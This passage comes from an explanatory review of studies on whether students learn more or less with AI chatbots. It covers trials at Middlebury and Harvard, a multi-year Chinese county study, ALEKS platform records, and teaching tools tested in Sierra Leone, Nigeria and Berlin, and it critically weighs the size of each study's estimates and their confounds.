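In the second fraction trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, while the comparison group solved 77%. Neither the non-users nor the comparison group had AI help, so the gap between them is probably due largely to the kind of person who ignores an available chatbot. People who ask for hints may also differ from those who ask for answers. The short test beforehand found no significant differences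 between these groups, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed some.

In one of the German programming experiments, Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that six students who had access to the chatbot but never used it improved by 7.8 questions, more than the others with access.

Shen and Tamkin grouped their AI users by six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each group. Those who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while those who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39%. People who repeatedly asked it to find errors or check their code scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so they may have asked for so much help because they found the tasks hard.

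Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, collected both kinds of evidence in a mathematical proof course at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. They studied 153 students and gave a random half early access to two tools. One was a chatbot, running on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, that took any question and was instructed to give hints instead of full solutions. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

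While only the early group had access to AI, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the next exam, taken without AI, its scores were 2.47 points lower after adjusting for the previous exam, with a 95% range from 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher. That gap could be due to chance, so the students may not have lost anything. But the range includes only very small gains, so this is stronger evidence of little or no benefit than a trial too small to detect a gain would be.

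Later, all the students could use both tools as they liked. Every additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third exam, even among students with similar earlier scores and confidence. Requests for comments on their own proofs were not associated with lower scores. The chatbot messages may not have caused the lower scores, however. Less confident students sent more of them, and a student who began to struggle after the second exam would probably ask for more help and do worse on the third.

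Chen and colleagues think students were offloading their reasoning, and they recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their randomized comparison can't support that advice on its own, because the early group received both tools together. The chatbot also made mistakes in the two conversations they print, mixing up two terms in a formula in one and misdiagnosing a student's counting error in the other. The Turkish trial's comparison of two chatbots is better evidence that giving answers on request does harm.

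## Do chatbots help students learn more per hour?

Students who get answers from a chatbot often finish sooner. If they later score low on a test, they may have learned less per hour, or they may only have studied for fewer hours. More exercises would help students who stop too early, but would do little for those who learn almost nothing from each exercise.

Total learning is the hours studied multiplied by the amount learned per hour. In the invented example of two classes, the class with the chatbot learned more per hour but less in total, because it studied for 8 hours instead of 12. At the same rate, it would have needed two more hours to catch up.

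### Do students study for less time?

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in study time in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that adapts to each student. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover courses from Grade 5 to college algebra. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by reading and adjusting a plot on the screen.

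Time spent on graph problems stayed steady, but after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems began to fall relative to graph problems. Eleven quarters later it was down 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. These are averages, so not everyone necessarily sped up. If students did a fifth of the problems in a fifth of the usual time and the rest at normal speed, the method would show roughly the drop seen in college.

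The records don't show who used AI, but a placement test on the same platform lets us compare supervised and unsupervised results. Time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when students took the test unsupervised, but it didn't fall when they were supervised. Students who had become better at word problems would have been faster in both settings.

A college student who spends 27% less time has to learn 37% more per minute to learn the same amount. The placement test results suggest that this didn't happen. On supervised tests, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 43%. This estimate is much less certain than the one for time. It is based on only 6,698 answers, its 95% range is a fall of 2% to 44%, and the students who took the placement test were not those in the study-time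 records. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Giving everyone the same time

To measure how a chatbot affects study efficiency, researchers have to keep study time equal. Contractor and Reyes did this in the Middlebury trial by giving everyone up to 35 minutes. Students who finished early had to stay for at least the first 50 minutes of the session, so they gained little by rushing. Most students used the full 35 minutes.

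Each student studied blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR, starting from an introductory text of about 1,300 words. Every correct test answer and every point on the essay earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the material as well as to write a good essay. Students without AI answered about 31% of multiple-choice questions on their topic correctly before studying and 56% afterwards. Students allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher on the later test, so they learned roughly 28% more in the same time.

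| Outcome | Effect of being allowed AI | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | +0.28 SD | +0.04 to +0.53 |
| Test a week later | +0.21 SD | -0.01 to +0.44 |
| Essay written while AI was available | +0.34 SD | +0.05 to +0.63 |
| Essay written without AI a week later | +0.24 SD | -0.03 to +0.51 |

Both results from the second week are barely compatible with no effect. Extra study between the sessions can't explain them, because students didn't know that more tests were coming, only 5% looked anything up about their topic, and none said they had studied it. The gap on the test shrank from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points, but with so few students this could be due to chance rather than a fading benefit.

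The AI group's largest advantage in the later essays was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), which suggests that these students remembered more about the topic. Contractor and Reyes averaged ratings from human graders and an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1. Neither the graders nor the model was told which students had been allowed AI.

Reanalysis changed some of these figures. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put the gain a week later at 5.1 points and found little improvement in the first essays. The immediate test gain was almost unchanged, at 0.27 SD.

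### How much of the gain was rule-breaking?

Rule-breaking probably inflated the immediate result. Supervisors caught about 3% of the students in the group without AI breaking the rules, and the rate in the AI group was 5.6 percentage points higher. In the survey a week later, 1% of the students without AI admitted using unauthorized help, and the AI group's rate was 9.6 points higher.

The estimate that cheating explains 17 to 22% of the gain comes from multiplying these differences by the score gap between those who admitted cheating and the rest. That gap was 16.4 points, so increasing the share who admitted cheating by 9.6 percentage points would raise a group's average by 1.6 points.

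Leaving out the students whom supervisors caught cheating reduces the gain to 0.24 SD. A stricter check, leaving out everyone who admitted cheating, reduces it to 0.15 SD, about half its original size. Neither figure is clearly right, because removing students after the experiment makes the groups less comparable, and some cheating probably went both unseen and unadmitted. The later test doesn't have these problems.

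Some other trials that gave everyone the same amount of time, such as the German sunscreen experiment and the Esperanto trial at Nottingham, found no gain. But the 14 other trials that Contractor and Reyes pool show an average gain of 0.19 SD, so the Middlebury gain is not unusually large.

### When tutoring wins and when delegation wins

Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to explain how one chatbot could both help and harm learning. In the model, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge, which improves the essay because a student who understands the topic has more to say. Writing also improves the essay directly.

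A student can use AI as a tutor or have it write the essay. As a tutor, AI helps the student learn more from each unit of effort spent on research. If AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer affects it, so the student has one less reason to work.

A small example shows how these effects compete. Suppose that one unit of either kind of effort produces one unit of knowledge, and that the student cares equally about knowledge and the essay. The formulas are then:

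- knowledge = (1 + *t*) × research + writing
- essay quality = writing + knowledge

Here *t* is the extra knowledge that tutoring adds to each unit of research, and it is zero without AI. The first unit of effort is barely tiring, but the strain of a little more effort rises in proportion to the amount already done. The student stops when that strain equals the benefit of the extra effort.

Without AI, a unit of research is worth 2, because the knowledge counts once for its own sake and once for improving the essay. A unit of writing is worth 3, because it also improves the essay directly. The student therefore does 2 units of research and 3 of writing, and ends up with 5 units of knowledge.

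Now let *t* be 0.5. If the student still writes the essay, research is worth 3 instead of 2, so the student does more of it and learns more from it. If AI writes the essay, knowledge counts only for its own sake, so research is worth 1.5 and writing, such as taking notes, is worth 1.

| | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI tutors (*t* = 0.5), student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
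| AI tutors (*t* = 0.5), AI writes | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| AI tutors (*t* = 1), AI writes | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| AI tutors (*t* = 1.5), AI writes | 2.5 | 1 | 7.25 |

With these numbers, a student who delegates the essay breaks even only if tutoring doubles the return to research. Average learning can also rise while some students learn less. When *t* is 0.5, students who write the essay themselves gain 2.5 units and those who delegate it lose 1.75, so a class of AI users would learn more on average as long as fewer than about 59% of them delegated.

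The student may delegate even if the AI's essay is worse. With *t* at 0.5, the student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but an AI essay of about 7.4 is good enough to hand in because it saves so much effort. If the student also values the free time at 3 units, an essay of 4.4 is enough. The Middlebury students had little use for free time because they couldn't leave, whereas a student at home on a Friday evening has many uses for it.

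Motivation matters too. A student who cares only about the essay still gains 3 units of knowledge without AI, because a good essay requires some knowledge, but gains none when delegating to AI.

The model fits the results, but Contractor and Reyes built it partly to explain them, so the fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Students allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. But in the table, writing's share of effort falls from 60% to 50% with tutoring alone and to 40% with both tutoring and delegation, so the shift doesn't show whether students were delegating as well as being tutored. The model also leaves out wrong answers and false confidence, both of which could make tutoring less valuable.

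### Did delegating students learn less?

If the model is right, students who had AI write for them should do well on the first essay and lose that advantage a week later. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the AI users into those who had the chatbot do the work, those who worked with it, and those who did both. The table compares each group, in standard deviations (SD), with all the students who couldn't use AI.

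| Type of use | Students | First test | First essay | Later test | Later essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot did the work | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | -0.24 | -0.14 |
| Worked with the chatbot | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

The pattern matches the prediction but is weak evidence about learning. Among the seven students who delegated, the only clear change is that their essay advantage shrank sharply. A detector flagged 86% of the text in their first essays as machine-written, so they were bound to lose most of that advantage once they had to write for themselves. Their later test result ranges from about -1.0 to +0.5 SD, which includes both a severe loss and a substantial gain.

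Students also chose how to use the chatbot. Those who delegated had answered 43% of the questions correctly before studying, compared with 27% for those who worked with the chatbot, so they may have felt less need to study. They spent about a third less time reading and searching.

Even the size of the groups depends on who sorts the conversations. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort them, it put 18 students in the delegating group instead of 7. The comparison between groups is a reason to run a trial that assigns students to different ways of using a chatbot, as the Turkish trial partly did, but it can't replace such a trial.

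### What students expected

Students' beliefs about chatbots influence when they use them. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI expected it to add 25.5 points on the later test, far more than the measured 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it thought it had added 3.0.

Lack of experience with AI can't be the whole explanation, since more than 80% of Middlebury students already used it. Trying it on this task seems to explain the difference. Some students without AI may also have imagined having it during the test, which would make a guess of 25 points reasonable.

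Students who had been allowed to use AI were less accurate about its effect on other people. They thought it had raised their classmates' scores by 11.2 points, nearly four times as much as their own. Students without AI guessed that it had raised others' scores by 14.2 points.

Contractor and Reyes asked students to explain AI's effects in their own words. Of those who named any effect on learning, 69% described both a benefit and a harm. Explaining concepts was the most common benefit, and taking shortcuts was the most common harm. Students therefore understood the trade-off fairly well, but they could badly misjudge its size.

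### The Harvard physics tutor

The most striking early claim about study efficiency comes from a physics course at Harvard. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor based on OpenAI's GPT with the course's usual active learning classes, in which students work on problems together while an instructor gives feedback. Active learning is a demanding comparison because it generally works better than ordinary lectures.

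The experiment covered two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. The 194 students were randomly split into two groups. In the first week, one group went to class while the other worked with the tutor at home, and the following week they swapped. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that students scored an average of 4.4 after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after one in class. It also reports that they learned about twice as much with the tutor, which refers to the improvement in scores and implies a starting average of about 2.8. Kestin and colleagues put the difference at 0.63 standard deviations after adjusting for earlier test results, according to the blog post *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025). Students also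 said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

Students with the tutor also spent less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. Contractor and Reyes note that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of study time from learning per hour, because these students could work at their own pace. But students who learn more in less time must be learning more per hour, so the difference in study time strengthens the case here. If they improved twice as much in a fifth less time, for instance, they would have learned two and a half times as much per minute.

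It is harder to tell how much of this came from the chatbot, because the instructors had prepared so much of the lesson. The tutor used the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use there. He also gave it the correct solutions, which protected students from most of the errors an ordinary chatbot would have made. Its instructions were to write only a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try for themselves first.

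Kestin and colleagues didn't test the same activities and solutions at home without a chatbot, so some of the benefit could have come from good written material that students worked through at their own speed. Miller's explanation partly supports this. Well-prepared students can get bored in class while others struggle to keep up, and the tutor let both groups set their own pace.

The tests came straight after the lessons, so they don't show how much students remembered later. The blogger, who built an AI tutor for an economics course, also regrets that the researchers didn't compare stronger and weaker students. Kestin recommends the tutor for introducing a topic before class and doesn't want it to replace teaching. In later trials with homework, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

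### An ordinary student with an ordinary chatbot

The Harvard result shows that a carefully prepared AI lesson can be an efficient way to learn new material. It is much weaker evidence about students who open ChatGPT at home, because they have no instructor's solutions and nobody checks that they do the session. KQED reports that the Harvard team scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom.

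Offering a tutor without such a schedule may even reduce how much students study. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered participation in the online learning system by 0.90 SD and final grades by 0.37 SD.

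The Middlebury trial is closer to ordinary use because students had a standard chatbot and could decide what to ask it. It suggests that students who would spend half an hour on a new topic anyway can learn somewhat more by using a chatbot, at least if they have a decent text to read and a reason to remember the material. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that AI will raise learning overall, because outside the laboratory many students probably use it to save time. Secondary students in the Chinese county, for example, finished their homework faster with AI.

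If learning grows steadily with time, a student who learns 28% more per minute, as at Middlebury, could stop roughly 22% sooner without learning less, or about seven minutes early in a 33-minute session. The saving could be somewhat larger because students usually learn less in the last minutes than in the first, or smaller because some of the gain came from cheating. High-school and college students on ALEKS cut their time on word problems by 27 to 31%. That is more than 22%, so even with a gain as large as Middlebury's they would have learned slightly less than before, though mathematics practice is a different task from reading about carbon capture.

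## What happened when students used chatbots unsupervised for months?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between 15 minutes and a few weeks, usually with a researcher or teacher nearby. At home, students can use any chatbot for any assignment, and the effects may take months to appear. In late 2025, Microsoft (2025) noted that there were still no long-term data on how generative AI affected learning. Researchers have since analysed years of records from Chinese schools and the American mathematics platform ALEKS.

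### Three school years in one Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied a county of more than a million people with an annual economic output of just under $6,000 per person. In June 2025, the local education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students. The students reported when they first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers told them to look up their accounts' registration dates before answering.

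The bureau also supplied results from the closed-book exams that the schools hold every month in seven to nine subjects. These cover 30 school months from September 2022 to June 2025, though only students in grades 9 and 12 have records for all three years. For 18,345 students, the data also include 20 months of homework scores and completion times, with times measured from when a student opened an assignment to when they submitted it.

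The researchers compared students who started using AI with the roughly 20% who had never used it by June 2025. They scaled exam scores so that 100 is the average for students not yet using AI, so each point is 1% of that average. Suppose a student first used AI in October 2024, and their average exam score fell from 100 in September to 81 in March. If the scores of students who never used AI rose from 100 to 101 over the same months, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 points. The researchers averaged such differences over all starting months.

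### Better homework, lower exam scores

After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off.

In the Turkish trial, students with plain GPT-4 did worse on an exam in the same 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the loss came faster there because the chatbot already had the practice problems, while the Chinese students had to work out for themselves how to get their homework done. Gaps in knowledge may also have built up, making later lessons harder to follow.

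The high-school entrance exam (Zhongkao) and the college entrance exam (Gaokao) matter far more to students than the monthly exams, and outside experts write and mark them. On average, AI users scored about 5 to 7% lower on these exams than non-users. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the estimated loss was 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* that this effect takes two years to emerge fully. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had only one exam date after students started using AI. They compared students who had started in different years, and early starters may have differed from late starters in other ways. Few students used AI before 2024, so the two-year figures come from a small group.

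A slow build-up is still plausible, since the entrance exams cover several years of material and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. But if AI harmed only the learning of new material, early users' losses should have been smaller on the entrance exams than on the monthly exams. They were slightly larger than the monthly exam losses, which were 21% in grade 9 and 14% in grade 12. The difference may be due to chance, or students may have struggled more with entrance exam questions that combine several topics.

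### Who lost most?

| Students or subject | Loss on monthly exams after 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and mathematics | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | 24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | 17% |
| Top third on earlier exams | 24% |
| Bottom third on earlier exams | 16% |
| AI use of 5 hours a week or more | 30% |
| AI use of up to 1 hour a week | 5% |

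Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which may explain their smaller losses. Boys lost 22% and girls 18%, mostly because boys reported using AI for more hours.

The gap between stronger and weaker students' losses is smaller than it looks, because the losses are percentages of the overall average. If scores roughly followed a bell curve, the top third would have started at about 111 and lost about 22% of that, while the bottom third would have started at about 87 and lost about 18%. Stronger students did not gain from AI here, whereas they seemed to in the German programming experiments.

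We would expect this link with hours of use if AI caused the loss. But it is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned students their hours of use, because students who were losing interest in school may have chosen to use AI more.

### Inferring outsourcing from homework times

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't watch students do their homework, so they inferred outsourcing from how long it took. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment. The researchers therefore classified AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully. By this measure, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing, including 50% who were outsourcing fully.

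Other patterns support this interpretation. The fastest AI users did very badly on exams despite very high homework scores, which were about what one would expect from Chinese AI models that answer around 90% of ordinary school questions correctly. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with better homework did worse on exams, whereas the opposite was true of other students. As time spent on homework rose from 45 to 50 minutes, homework scores fell and exam scores rose, as if students were doing more of the work themselves.

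The share of all students who had fully outsourced their homework by the end of the study must be below 40%. The Substack essay *the 50 percent problem* puts it at about half, but that figure applies only to students who had used AI for more than five months, and only about 80% of all students had used AI at all.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment had about the same exam scores as non-users who spent as long. The AI users' homework scores were higher, so they probably used AI for the homework. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that most students studied less because of AI, but that those who studied as long as before learned no less per hour.

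The Economist took the study as a sign that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently, according to *the 50 percent problem*. The essay objects that comparing students with equal study times hides the main harm, which is that most AI users studied less. It also cites counts from Strömberg. Only 20 AI users ever averaged 75 minutes of homework, each in a single month, and after five months of use only four averaged more than 65. The apparent advantage of AI users with the longest homework times is therefore based on very few students.

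Comparing students who studied for equal times is a fair but rough way to measure learning per hour. Students who kept working for an hour when they could have finished in half that time may have been more determined or had stricter parents. If so, their extra effort could hide a loss from AI. Their earlier exam scores were close to average, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They did no better than non-users, so the result is no evidence that AI helped them learn.

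### Could something else have lowered the scores?

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points out that students reported their own AI use. Strömberg and colleagues reply that exam scores didn't begin to fall before the reported start dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did, but would not change its eventual size.

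Some students may also have hidden their AI use. In a separate study of 70 undergraduates that Rismanchian and colleagues describe, more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. Hidden users in the Chinese comparison group would make the loss look smaller than it was. But hardly any students who said they had never used AI had suspiciously short homework times, which is surprising given that the survey came from their teachers.

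Students also chose whether to use AI, so the researchers checked whether users and non-users were similar beforehand. Among the students now in grade 12, those who later used AI and those who didn't had almost identical scores on the Zhongkao in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. This is good evidence that the groups started out equal, though they might still have developed differently later.

The groups also had similar recorded family incomes, but this is less reassuring because the income records look unreliable. They list about three-quarters of families as earning less than 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, although the county's monthly output per person is more than three times that.

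A more serious possibility is that something else lowered students' scores just as they started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents migrating for work, which may lead their children both to use AI and to do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls almost never happened without AI. Among 212,370 monthly observations of students not affected by AI, only four were followed by a fall of 12% or more over the next six to ten months. If family crises or lost motivation often caused such falls, the falls should also have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when most students were not yet using AI. Such events are therefore very unlikely to explain most of the loss, though they could have added to it.

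The results by subject are harder to explain. Students used AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30 to 40% used it for each of the other subjects, but the largest losses were in politics and geography. If 40% of all students, or half of the AI users, used it for politics, those students would have had to lose about 54% to produce the 27% loss among AI users as a group, assuming the others lost nothing. Perhaps students underreported which subjects they used AI for, or heavy AI use in some subjects reduced their effort in all of them. A general loss of interest in school would also fit these results.

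Teachers might have made exams easier as students got worse, which would distort comparisons over time. To check, the researchers used county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions, and found a similar loss of about 23%. They also found no sign that students who never used AI did worse when more of their classmates used it.

### Is the loss too large to believe?

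A loss of 1.4 standard deviations (SD) is enormous for education research. Averaging across subjects roughly doubles the SD figure compared with a single subject, as explained earlier, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. *The 50 percent problem* puts the learning loss in American schools after the pandemic at about 0.25 SD in mathematics, less than a third as much.

Strömberg and colleagues defend the size of their estimate by noting that the Turkish trial found a similar percentage loss. This is weak support, because the Turkish loss was only 0.19 standard deviations.

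The 20% drop in exam scores also seems too large for the study time lost. Students spent about 35 hours a week in class and 7 to 9 hours on their main homework, so finishing homework faster reduced their total study time by only 5 to 6%. The researchers suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn, and that students who outsourced it probably outsourced other schoolwork too. Students may also have learned little in the 45 minutes they still spent on homework. If it taught them nothing, they would have lost between a sixth and a fifth of their useful study time. A 20% loss is therefore possible, but only if homework taught the average AI user almost nothing or if it normally teaches more per hour than lessons.

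It is also odd that such a large loss caused so little alarm. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025. They argue that few people were alarmed because administrators saw only small effects before 2024, and because a teacher of one subject often sees a student's score fall by 20% for other reasons. That explains why a teacher might overlook one student's decline, but it is less convincing for a class of 50 or 60, in which dozens of students would have been getting worse.

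The evidence that exam scores fell after students started using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much AI lowered them. Researchers need to repeat the study elsewhere, preferably with direct records of AI use.

### Ten years of records from an American platform

The ALEKS study by Rismanchian and colleagues doesn't depend on students' reports. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less and less time on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, relative to graph problems. Among college students, the time fell by an average of 2.8% a quarter.

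Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems, so the later drop reversed the earlier trend. ALEKS had also not added AI tutoring of its own.

The researchers measured learning with the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course new students can take. Students usually take it once without supervision, practise on the platform and then take it again. The researchers looked at the second attempt. Since ALEKS chooses most questions based on a student's earlier answers, they used only the one question in 30 that it assigns at random.

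The 25% fall in the odds of solving a word problem, mentioned earlier, comes from supervised tests. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% relative to graph problems. A harder test or weaker students would probably have moved the odds in the same direction in both settings. Most likely, students used AI on the unsupervised tests and had learned less by the time they took the supervised ones.

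The fall on supervised tests is less certain than this contrast suggests. The researchers estimate a 25% fall by assuming that results got steadily worse each quarter. If they instead assume a single drop when ChatGPT appeared, the fall is 18% and no longer statistically significant.

News coverage has also exaggerated the effect. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80% to 60% correct as a 25% reduction in odds. A 25% reduction in odds would lower 80% correct (4 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). A fall to 60% would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

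A drop from 80% to 75% correct would be a relative fall of about 6%. For questions that half the students used to get right, the relative fall would be about 14%. These figures are averages over all students, whether or not they used AI, so the fairest Chinese comparison is the estimated 9.9% fall in the county's average score. The figures are similar, but the tests and students were too different for this to confirm the size of either effect.

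### Why can a one-hour experiment and a two-year record disagree?

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury, students allowed to use AI scored higher than the others on a test straight after studying, while the Chinese students who used AI fell far behind. Both results could be right, because the Middlebury students had a fixed time to study and couldn't leave early. If the Chinese students had learned 28% more per minute, as at Middlebury, but spent 30% less time on homework, they would have learned about 10% less from it.

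The students also used AI differently. At Middlebury, 7 of the 73 AI users (about 10%) had the chatbot do the work, while homework times suggest that 81% of experienced Chinese users outsourced theirs. A student given an unfamiliar topic by a researcher has some reason to be curious about it, but one with several assignments due on Monday has more reason to finish quickly and, after a few months of using a chatbot, knows how to do so.

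Short experiments can also miss losses that accumulate. A student who copies fractions homework may do fine on that week's lesson and then struggle with equations a month later. The UK classroom trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) measured learning through students' everyday tasks on a mathematics platform, which the researchers acknowledge gives only a partial view of how learning develops.

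Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies systematically underestimate the long-run harm from AI, but that doesn't follow for every use of AI. The Turkish trial found a loss within a single session, and students who use a chatbot mainly for explanations might gain more over time. Even in the Chinese county, the loss after five months of use was smaller in 2025 than in early 2023.

Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in how students came to use AI. Access was random at Middlebury, but students in the Chinese county chose whether to use AI, so the researchers there had to rule out other explanations one at a time. A direct test would randomly assign whole schools to different homework rules for a year, such as supervised or ordinary homework, and compare their results on the same closed-book exams.

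## Do chatbots designed for teaching work better?

The chatbots that students in the Chinese county used at home would do a whole assignment on request. A teaching tool is a chatbot configured for instruction, for example to give hints or draw on course material. In Turkey, students who used the hint-giving version of GPT-4 avoided the exam loss, and Harvard's carefully prepared tutor did well in two physics lessons. Trials of other teaching tools have found clear gains, no effect and, in one case, a large apparent loss.

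### What a teaching tool changes

Most teaching tools run on the same models as ordinary chatbots. Developers usually start by changing the instructions so that the model gives hints instead of answers, as in Turkey. Hints leave students some of the practice that a full solution would take away. But they also annoy students who only want to check one step, and those students can switch to an ordinary chatbot.

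Many tools also use retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model draw on course material. Software cuts the readings into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then turns a student's question into a list too, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt. Asked why a tax on petrol stations raises the price drivers pay, the model can then answer with the course's terms and examples. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the relevant passage or the model misreads it.

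Teachers can also give the chatbot checked solutions, as they did in Turkey. This prevents many errors, but teachers have to prepare material for every exercise. Schools can schedule time for the tool and put a teacher in the room, which makes students more likely to use it and less able to skip the work. But a class with a new tool, a new lesson plan and an attentive teacher differs from an ordinary class in several ways, so a trial can't easily show which of them mattered.

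### Study modes

In 2025 the main chatbot companies added teaching modes to products that students already used. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for its chatbot Claude in April, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to its chatbot Gemini in August. All three take students through a problem in steps, with hints and guiding questions. Teachers don't need to set them up, but the chatbots have no information about what a course has covered unless someone provides it. Students can also switch back to ordinary chat at any time.

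In November 2026, Google announced that it would bring its version, Guided Learning, to every Google Classroom, the company's software for managing school classes, and that some American schools would try it in Google Search, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026).

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI had already tested Guided Learning with 1,763 students aged 13 and over in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, as *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, although their teachers received the same one-day training.

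Teachers did much of the work. They set the learning objectives and wrote starter prompts before each lesson. In class they introduced the topic, had pairs of students work through it with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up.

An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Few students missed the final test. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of experiments, lists 1,637 students who took it.

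Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress. The figure is this high for a two-month trial because students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain little in a year. The comparison implies a yearly gain of only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD, so almost any successful programme there will appear to produce about a year of progress.

Their estimate of 0.38 SD for students who completed 12 hours with Gemini is harder to accept. It is close to the average gain divided by 69%, the share of students who reached 12 hours. That calculation attributes the whole gain to those students and none to someone who stopped at 11 hours. The researchers also estimated that each hour added 0.016 SD, or about 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

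Extra lessons may explain part of the gain. The timetable included about 24 hours of mathematics over the eight weeks, but some classes used Gemini for longer than that. These classes either gave up every ordinary lesson or, more likely, added extra time.

Students rarely tried to get Gemini to do the work for them. 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers, and about 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. The students shared a screen with a classmate and had a teacher nearby, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would do at home.

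Stronger students benefited much more than weaker ones. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor reading and inexperience with computers held weaker students back.

### An ordinary chatbot with a teacher in Nigeria

The teacher-guided sessions in Nigeria with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, produced almost the same gain, 0.24 SD in English. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes these sessions, which took place after school at schools such as Edo Boys High School in Benin City.

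The two results are not directly comparable, because the Nigerian students got extra hours of English, while most of the lessons in Sierra Leone replaced other mathematics lessons. But the Nigerian result shows that students can gain from a programme whose chatbot has no special tutoring mode, if teachers provide the structure.

### A tutor beside the textbook in Berlin

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested an AI tutor with no teacher involved. In February 2025 they gave 334 students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also question a GPT-4-based tutor that drew on the readings, and a third got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading without it. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and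 earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

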